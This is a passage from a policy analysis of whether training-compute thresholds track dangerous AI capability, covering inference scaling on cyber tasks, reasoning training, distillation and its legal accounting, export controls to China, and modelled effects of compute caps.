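The small gains in software are not very informative, because the extended budgets were less than twice the usual ones. The HealthBench result is more informative, because scores barely changed even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

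### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

Among dangerous capabilities, hacking has the best evidence on the effect of inference-time compute. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

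AISI's July results measure the effect by time horizon, here the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The budget also affects the measured rate of progress, with the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

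AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would need, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

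Newer models seem to get more out of a large inference budget mainly because they can solve harder tasks and do so more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues found less consistent progress in reducing the number of tokens models need for tasks they can already solve. They also found that newer models gain less from splitting a budget into many short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the later models did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones.

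### Training a model to reason

A model has to be able to use a long chain of reasoning well, and developers now train models to do this. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, often in mathematics or programming, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to right answers. The compute used for this counts as training compute because the process changes the model's parameters, but an operation used this way can raise capability far more than one used in pre-training.

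Epoch AI's main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably made by training GPT-4o to reason. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that the same amount of additional pre-training would have made almost no difference. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

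OpenAI has not published o1's training compute or confirmed which model it started from. The comparison with GPT-4o also mixes two changes, because o1 had extra training and produced longer reasoning for each question. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to use longer outputs. On this view, users have to pay for more inference to get the benefit.

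Ord also thinks that scaling reinforcement learning gives poor returns (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). In OpenAI's published chart for o1, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training algorithms can make the curve much steeper. Both sides could be right if the first small amount of reasoning training was extremely productive, with each later gain requiring much more compute.

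GPT-5 shows how much this can weaken the link between training compute and capability. Each earlier GPT model used much more compute than the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding.

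According to Epoch AI, reasoning training let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its hypothetical example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of refinement could have produced an equally good model. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time than it had with competitors catching up. It instead did as much reasoning training as it could on a smaller model.

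Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary. In 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last much more than a year before reasoning training made up most of the total, and further gains would then require larger training budgets again.

It is hard to say how far this had gone by late 2026, because no measured split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning appears to be public for the leading models. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that major gains were coming from more reinforcement learning and that the laboratories were concentrating on it. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor disclosed spending more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5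 model than on pre-training the base model. The article says the same is true at the frontier laboratories, but one smaller company's coding model is weak evidence for that.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence that the shift matters for dangerous skills. It was far better at hacking than Kimi K3, even though material about cyberattacks had been removed. Much more reinforcement learning on the same base model seems to have outweighed that removal.

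The shift also makes compute harder for outsiders to estimate. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less fully than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their top speed during reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% during pre-training. Someone who knew only the number of chips and hours could easily misjudge the number of operations by a factor of three.

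### One model, many levels of capability

The treatment in AISI's experiments was a larger token budget, which increased the model's success at hacking without changing its training compute. This effect follows Fleming and DeMets's pathway 3, which bypasses the surrogate. It also violates Prentice's fourth criterion more plainly than the differences between developers did, because the same model's capability varied with its token budget.

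Anyone who wants to validate compute against dangerous capability therefore has to choose a token budget first, and that choice may affect the result. A larger budget would not necessarily weaken the correlation, because models with more training compute may also gain more from extra tokens, which would widen the differences between large and small models. Ruiloba Portilla found some support for this in two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using software tools in conversation.

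Training compute fails as a surrogate in a different way with GPT-5, which used less of it than GPT-4.5 but was more capable. In the notation for many trials, the change in compute (α) is negative and the change in capability (β) is positive. A regulator who took the lower compute as a sign of lower capability would have got the direction wrong, as in the surrogate paradox. However, this is only one pair of models, and outsiders estimated the compute of both.

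The law does not yet account for either change. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's non-binding code in September 2026, and found that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison leaves out California, New York and Illinois, whose thresholds also depend on training compute. Some duties do cover how people use a model, such as the requirement that developers above a threshold report serious incidents. But no amount of inference can make the law apply to a model below the threshold.

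Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 with enough inference-time compute. By Ruiloba Portilla's figure of 14 times as many tokens for each tenfold cut in training compute, closing that gap would take about 200 times as many tokens, and the model's performance might level off first. A tenfold gap, like the one between the EU's threshold and the American ones, looks easier to close.

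Late in 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference. Most of the laws already count reinforcement learning, but they weight each operation the same as one in pre-training. Adding inference to the total would achieve little, because even a run of 100 million tokens uses a negligible amount of compute next to 10^25 FLOP. A useful rule would have to limit or record the inference compute used on each task, but a developer cannot know in advance how much its users will choose to use.

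### Do cost, checking and the base model limit the danger?

Ord has argued that inference is expensive and that users pay for it every time, so only well-funded groups can increase capability this way. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects rapid growth of inference in everyday use to make open-weight models somewhat less important, presumably because the weights are less useful to someone who cannot afford to run them at length.

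The prices of cyber tests do not support this, because they are too low to stop many criminals. Attempts with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If 2% of such attempts at a hacking task succeed, each success costs about $500. A 100-million-token attempt at a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

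Cost is a barrier for tasks that need billions of tokens or have a tiny chance of success, but it falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of FrontierMath problems. That December, GPT-5.2 matched this result with 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. If costs fall tenfold each year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Ruiloba Portilla estimates a median yearly fall by a factor of 73 on a general index, but the result ranges from 27 to 32,000 depending on the method, so it is better to rely on Epoch AI's slower estimate.

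Others point out that more inference-time compute helps most where a model can check its work. The results on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam support this. It somewhat reduces the concern about biological weapons, because a model can propose a hundred protocols in an afternoon, but testing even one in a laboratory may take weeks. The concern about cyberattacks remains, because an attacker can run an exploit on a private copy of the software and see at once whether it works. Attempts against a live network are riskier, since each failure may alert the defenders. More inference-time compute can also help without an outside check, as it did when o1 gained 29 points on science questions.

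The need for a strong base model is the best supported of these limits. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving well before its budget ran out. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, though cheap, did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning training also depends on what the model learned in pre-training. Epoch AI says that developers can trade training compute against inference compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

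This supports using compute to rule out very small models, which no affordable number of tokens would make dangerous. It is less reassuring about models just below a threshold. AISI's comparisons show that a weak model stops improving with more tokens, but they do not show how much training compute is needed to produce a strong one, and better algorithms reduce that amount every year.

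## Can distilled models inherit capability without the training compute?

Better algorithms and longer reasoning help a developer get more out of its own training compute, while distillation can let it benefit from another company's. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the *teacher*. The teacher's ability may come from a very large training run, but the student's training compute total doesn't include that run.

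### How distillation works

Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the version of distillation that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the developer runs both models on the same input, compares their probabilities, and adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

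KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. It is large when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher makes likely. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the teacher gives them 70%, 20% and 10% while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Then

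0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

and training pushes this number towards zero.

Companies rarely let outsiders see all of a model's probabilities, so a developer who wants to learn from a competitor's model collects its answers and trains the student to predict that text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that people now usually use "distillation" to mean this, and that "synthetic data" would describe it better. The goal is the same as in training on the probabilities, because a student that predicts the teacher's text as well as possible has the teacher's probabilities. But the text shows only the token the teacher picked at each position, not how likely the alternatives were, so the student needs more examples.

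In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct them. The loss is usually the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this on artificial problems that combine looking up numbers with following a procedure. With the reverse divergence, a student learned a new procedure from its teacher but not new facts, so it followed the right steps with the wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. With the ordinary divergence, it did learn the facts. This is probably because the teacher can't reinforce a fact that the student never writes. If the result holds more widely, on-policy distillation would pass on hacking skill more easily than the specific facts that much hazardous biology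 depends on, but training on the teacher's text could pass on both.

### How much students gain

The best-known example comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, then fine-tuned six existing open-weight models on them without reinforcement learning. The table gives results on AIME, a competition for American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions.

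| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student based on Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student based on Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student based on Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 32 billion with reinforcement learning instead | 47.0% | 55.0% |

Distillation worked much better for the 32-billion-parameter model than reinforcement learning of its own, and it was very cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, the fine-tuning took

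6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

or less than a two-thousandth of the roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP that Alibaba had spent on pre-training the Qwen model.

This does not show that a small training run can replace a large one. Counting only active parameters, R1's base model used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the student had as much pre-training compute as the teacher and gained only the benefit of R1's reasoning training from distillation. The smallest student is a better test because its base used only about a twentieth as much compute. It scored three times as high on AIME as GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, but its score on the science questions was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

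Small students of much larger models show a similar unevenness. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters, on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a harder set, its score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%, but training on only questions and final answers raised it to 11%. Meta's own fine-tuned version of the model scores about 78% on GSM8K, so the low starting score there mostly reflects an untuned model that does not yet answer questions properly, which makes the gain less impressive than it looks.

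Busbridge and colleagues at Apple studied distillation more systematically in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025). They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, had the students match the teachers' probabilities during pre-training, and measured prediction error. A teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's own error. A teacher too strong for its student could make the student worse. With enough data and compute, ordinary training reached as low an error as distillation.

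Distillation saved compute when the teacher already existed or would be used to train many students. When a developer had to train a teacher for only one student, spending the compute directly on the student usually worked better. On this evidence, distillation mostly spreads the compute from one large training run across several models. Whoever trains the student saves compute, but someone still had to use compute to train the teacher.

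### Where students fall short

Distilled models tend to do worst outside the tasks they learned from the teacher. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but on tasks the training examples hardly covered, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on the math benchmark GSM8K rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, using about 2% of its original training compute. They add that such small models seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

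*Position* (2026) plausibly argues that students trained only on final answers can learn shortcuts that work on typical questions but fail on longer ones or on new combinations of familiar steps. Copying the teacher's reasoning may not fully solve this. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared reasoning patterns in people, R1 and R1's students. The students' patterns correlated at 0.32 with the teacher's, compared with 0.39 for the same models before distillation, although that difference could be due to chance. Because the study measured how models reason rather than whether their answers are right, it is a reason for caution about unfamiliar problems but not evidence that the high scores are false.

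No published study appears to have compared distilled and undistilled models of equal compute on tests of dangerous capability. General benchmark scores could overstate or understate a distilled model's dangerous capability. The model might imitate a virology protocol fluently but fail when an experiment goes wrong, or a dangerous task might require only a narrow skill that the model has learned well.

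### The accusations of 2026

American companies say that Chinese competitors have distilled their models on a very large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek had extracted answers from its models through third-party services. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

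In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated another 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September it had accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

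The US government made its own accusation on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and said it made training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. Chen and Li (2026) reported the reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state newspaper Global Times.

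The number of exchanges does not measure how much capability the student models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that this role is large. His *How distillation is used today* says that developers use a stronger model's answers mainly to start reasoning training, typically with about a million prompts. By that standard, Anthropic's larger figures are more than enough for a useful dataset. But much more work follows, and Lambert thinks distillation's share of final performance is shrinking as developers do more reinforcement learning. Beren's *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls distillation helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

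Lambert and Beren are more convincing than the agencies on this point because they explain where in training the teacher model's answers help. OpenAI and Anthropic also compete with the companies they accuse. Still, Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer moves into a subject where others are far ahead, and a dangerous skill could be one.

### Whose compute should count?

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Another company trains a student with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10^24. The student's total depends on what else counts:

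| What counts | Amount added | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student's own run | 0 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Also generating 1 million answers of 10,000 tokens, with ten drafts for each one kept | 2 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^24 |
| Instead, generating 4 trillion of the 12 trillion training tokens | 8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Own run plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 2 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
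| Own run plus all of the teacher's training | 2 × 10^26 | 2.05 × 10^26 |

Using the teacher to generate answers for fine-tuning hardly changes the student's total training compute. If the teacher also generates a third of the pre-training text, the total more than doubles and puts the student over the EU's threshold, because the teacher uses about five times as many operations to generate a token as the student uses to train on it.

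Adding a share of the teacher's training compute to the student's total has an even larger effect, but nobody has a principled way to choose the share. Adding 2.5% would put the student over the EU's threshold, and adding 47.5% would put it over the American one. If the teacher's compute were divided equally among its students, each new student would lower the totals of the earlier ones. Counting all of the teacher's compute would give the student a higher total than the teacher, although the student is probably weaker.

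Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Discarded samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 and keeps ten must include the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. If somebody published the 4 trillion tokens in the example, the student's total would fall from 1.3 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^24, below the threshold, without any change to the student.

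Erben and colleagues had proposed a different rule in their study for the Commission. They would count distillation from a teacher that supplies probabilities during training, but exclude synthetic text that other developers could reuse, even if it was unpublished. Both rules are reasonable ways to decide which compute counts, but neither is designed to measure how much capability the student inherits. The Commission's rule is also hard to apply when the teacher is a competitor's model, because the student's developer doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has.

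Many student models start from an existing open-weight model, as R1's did, so the EU's rules on modified models also apply. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties for the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

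This rule uses compute as a surrogate for a significant change in the model, and it can fail badly for models distilled from R1. DeepSeek used about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP to turn the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model into a strong reasoner, while a third of Qwen's training compute would be about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test. Cursor's Composer 1.5 does if its reinforcement learning took more compute than the base model's pre-training. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that it can designate a model as a systemic risk even if the model is below the threshold.

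New York's original RAISE Act took a simpler approach and covered models distilled from a frontier model, regardless of their own training compute. According to the law-firm blog Alston Privacy, the distillation had to cost more than $5 million in compute. At $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The hypothetical student would have met that test if its whole run counted as distillation, but fine-tuning on the scale of R1's students costs only a few thousand dollars. The Act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, so it would have covered a large laboratory's smaller models but not a model distilled by a newcomer.

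Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments signed in March 2026 removed the clause, so it never took effect. New York adopted California's definition, which covers the original training run and later modifications but does not mention generating data. The Center for Data Innovation adds that developers can derive smaller models from a large one by other means, such as pruning, which removes some of the parameters.

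### When one model's treatment affects another

Distillation breaks an assumption behind all the methods of surrogate validation described earlier, that each patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment. Statisticians call a violation *interference between units*. Vaccines are the standard example, since vaccinating one child can protect another who did not get the vaccine. Without interference, the outcome of unit j depends on one treatment, and with it the outcome depends on everyone's:

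Y_j(Z_j) becomes Y_j(Z_1, Z_2, ..., Z_n)

Suppose distillation lets a student perform like an undistilled model whose compute lies halfway between its own and its teacher's on a logarithmic scale. The hypothetical student would then perform like a model trained with

√(5 × 10^24 × 2 × 10^26) ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

If a law had limited the teacher to 10^25 FLOP, the student would perform like a model trained with only 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's own compute would be the same with or without the limit, so it does not reflect this change in performance.

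Interference can also distort a study of the law itself. Suppose one company is capped at 10^25 FLOP but can still learn from an uncapped competitor's model trained with 2 × 10^26. By the same rule, the capped company's model would perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25, so the cap would look weak. If every company were capped, none could learn from such a model, and capability would fall much further. Results from a partial cap would therefore underestimate how much a universal cap could reduce capability.

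In vaccine trials, researchers often deal with interference by assigning whole villages to one treatment or the other, so that most of the people who affect each other are in the same group. AI developers don't divide into separate groups like this, because some train on data from other developers' models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. If the American accusations against Moonshot are right, some of Inkling's ability may have come from American models by way of a Chinese one.

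### The teacher was above the line

Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that somebody still had to train the teacher. If students learn only what their teachers can already do, new dangerous capabilities will appear first in large models, whose developers have to report them. A regulator would know about the teacher in the example before the student existed. The teacher's developer can also limit what students learn by blocking suspicious accounts, refusing dangerous requests and hiding the model's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* found that summaries of the reasoning still helped a student, but less than the full reasoning did. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking would fit this argument if K3 did learn from Claude.

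This is a good argument for watching the largest models, but it assumes that the best teachers are above the threshold. R1, however, took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including its reasoning training, which is less than half of the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one. Lambert reports that developers of fully open models have often found a smaller, unexpected model to be the best teacher. Developers can also train the student further with reinforcement learning after distillation, so it isn't necessarily limited to the teacher's ability.

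A report on the teacher also does not identify its students, which may have none of its safeguards. To find them, a regulator would need to know which models' outputs each developer had trained on. The closest requirement in current law is the EU's rule that developers publish a summary of their training content, but this would help little with a developer who had used fraudulent accounts and wanted to hide it.

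## Does limiting training compute limit capability?

A cap on training compute reduces danger only if capability still falls after developers adjust to the cap. A regulator therefore needs to know whether an intervention's effect on compute predicts its effect on capability. No country has tried a legal cap, so the evidence comes from experiments that vary only compute and from American export controls, which restricted Chinese companies' access to chips.

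### Experiments that change only compute

The strongest evidence comes from developers who train several models by the same recipe with different amounts of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They estimated each model's time horizon at a 50% success rate and fitted

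ln(time horizon) = constant + γ × ln(training compute)

with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark, but one slope γ for all of them. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the single slope explained 91% of the variation that the constants left over.

The 30 data points come from far fewer models, because the same Qwen model appears once for each benchmark. Gains also levelled off somewhat among the largest models. One likely reason is that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which was too little for the largest one. Adjusting for this raised the fit to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

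This is good evidence that a developer who cuts compute and changes nothing else will get a weaker model, by a fairly predictable amount. But it resembles a set of trials of one drug at several doses, which is a good guide to another dose and a poor guide to another drug. A developer under a legal cap would change other things too, and the interventions covered in earlier sections have very different effects:

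| Intervention | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller run, same recipe | Falls | Falls predictably |
| More efficient algorithm, same budget | Unchanged | Rises |
| Larger token budget in use | Unchanged | Rises, mostly on long or checkable tasks |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | Rises by a tiny fraction | Can rise a lot |
| Filtering hazardous biology from the training text | Almost unchanged | Falls in that subject |
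| OpenAI's move from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | Very likely fell | Rose on many tasks |

The trial-level association is close to perfect among experiments that change only the size of a run, but weak when the other interventions are included. Nobody appears to have calculated an R²_trial for compute, and the result would depend mostly on which interventions the researcher included.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

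The closest thing to a trial of limiting training compute began in October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. This is a natural experiment, meaning an event that treats two groups differently but wasn't designed as a study. Chinese developers are the treated group, and American developers are a rough comparison group.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projected that China would own less than 5% as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. Domestic chips cannot close the gap soon. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei could make a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. Export controls probably did not cause the whole gap, since American companies would have outspent Chinese ones anyway.

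The gap in capability looks smaller. By the estimates given earlier, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading American models by roughly four to ten months. But Chinese developers found several ways around the controls, so this gap can understate the effect of losing compute, just as a trial can understate a drug's effect when patients skip their pills.

Some of the chips were legal, including the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3 and R1. Nvidia had developed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with the export rules, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The US government restricted such modified chips a year later, but companies kept the ones they had bought. Smugglers supplied other chips. The newsletter AI Central reports three smuggling prosecutions in March 2026 alone, and nobody knows how many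 chips went undetected. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the controls themselves provide no way to detect diversion through third countries or check who uses a chip after its sale.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips through cloud services without breaking the rules. King estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's compute by over 60%.

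The treatment, American export controls, kept changing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial". President Trump scrapped a planned worldwide licensing system in May 2025, and in January 2026 his administration began allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. But Trump later said that China had bought none "because they chose not to". Brookings' *Ball game's over* adds that the Chinese authorities would not let companies return to American chips even if the companies wanted to. China's chip shortage in 2026 was therefore partly the result of its own government's decisions.

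Distillation from American models may also explain part of the small lag. If so, export controls, like any partial cap, limit capability less than a cap on every developer would.

It is harder to judge the popular claim that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 to argue that better algorithms can deliver near-frontier capability on restricted hardware, and that even the strictest controls would not stop progress. DeepSeek was certainly efficient. But efficiency was improving everywhere, so the question is whether DeepSeek was ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With efficiency gains of 3× a year, matching it 21 months later, when V3 came out, would have taken

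2.1 × 10^25 / 3^1.75 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

which is about what V3 used. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek was ahead of that trend, though not obviously ahead of a trend of 6× or 10× a year. American companies also had good reasons to make training cheaper. Scarcity may have helped, but one efficient company is weak evidence for it.

### How much growth would survive a cap?

Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows 4× a year, close to the 4.1× that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, and that algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year. Effective compute then grows by

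4 × 3 = 12× a year

A law that froze the largest runs at their present size would leave 3×. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so the share of progress that survives is

ln(3) / ln(12) ≈ 0.44

Under the cap, developers would need about 2.3 years to make one year's worth of uncapped progress. A capability that was one year away would arrive about 15 months late, and one that was three years away would arrive almost four years late. The result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency gains:

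| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute without a cap | Share of progress that survives the cap | Time needed under the cap for one year of uncapped progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 6.3× | 25% | 4.1 years |
| 3× | 12× | 44% | 2.3 years |
| 10× | 40× | 62% | 1.6 years |

Freezing training compute therefore slows capability growth without stopping it. To keep next year's models no more capable than this year's, a regulator would have to cut compute by as much as efficiency improved. Epoch AI estimates that improvement at 2× to 50× a year, so only a fiftyfold cut would give reasonable confidence that capability would not grow. If the largest run today used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cap would have to be 10^25 FLOP. The fiftyfold cut is a rough counterpart of the surrogate threshold effect.

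A temporary freeze could also end with a jump. If companies kept buying chips at the same rate during a three-year freeze, the first training run afterwards could be 4^3 = 64 times as large as the last run before it, and would also benefit from three years of better algorithms.

These growth rates also allow a crude check on the export controls. If effective compute grows 12× a year, a lag of four to ten months corresponds to 2.3 to 7.9 times less effective compute. China owns at least 20 times less compute than the United States, or about 12 times less if rented chips add 60%. Chinese developers therefore seem to do better than expected from their compute alone. But national totals don't reliably indicate the size of any single training run, partly because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

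### Does efficiency research need compute?

The 3× in the example assumes that research continues as before. Researchers test new methods by training models, so a shortage of compute could slow the improvements that weaken the cap. Whitfill and colleagues model this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

In the long run, algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at λ/b times the growth rate of the compute used for experiments (E), where λ measures how much additional experiments help and b measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Halving the growth of all research and training compute would then halve the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, Whitfill and colleagues project that slowing compute growth would delay a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033.

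In the example above, if experimental compute also grows 4× a year, λ/b is ln(3)/ln(4), or about 0.79. A law that held the growth of experimental compute to 2× a year would eventually reduce efficiency gains to 2^0.79, or about 1.7× a year. If experimental compute stopped growing, the rate of efficiency gains would gradually fall toward zero. With b = 1, where each doubling of efficiency halves the rate of further improvement, three years of research would make training 4.3 times as efficient, instead of 27 times.

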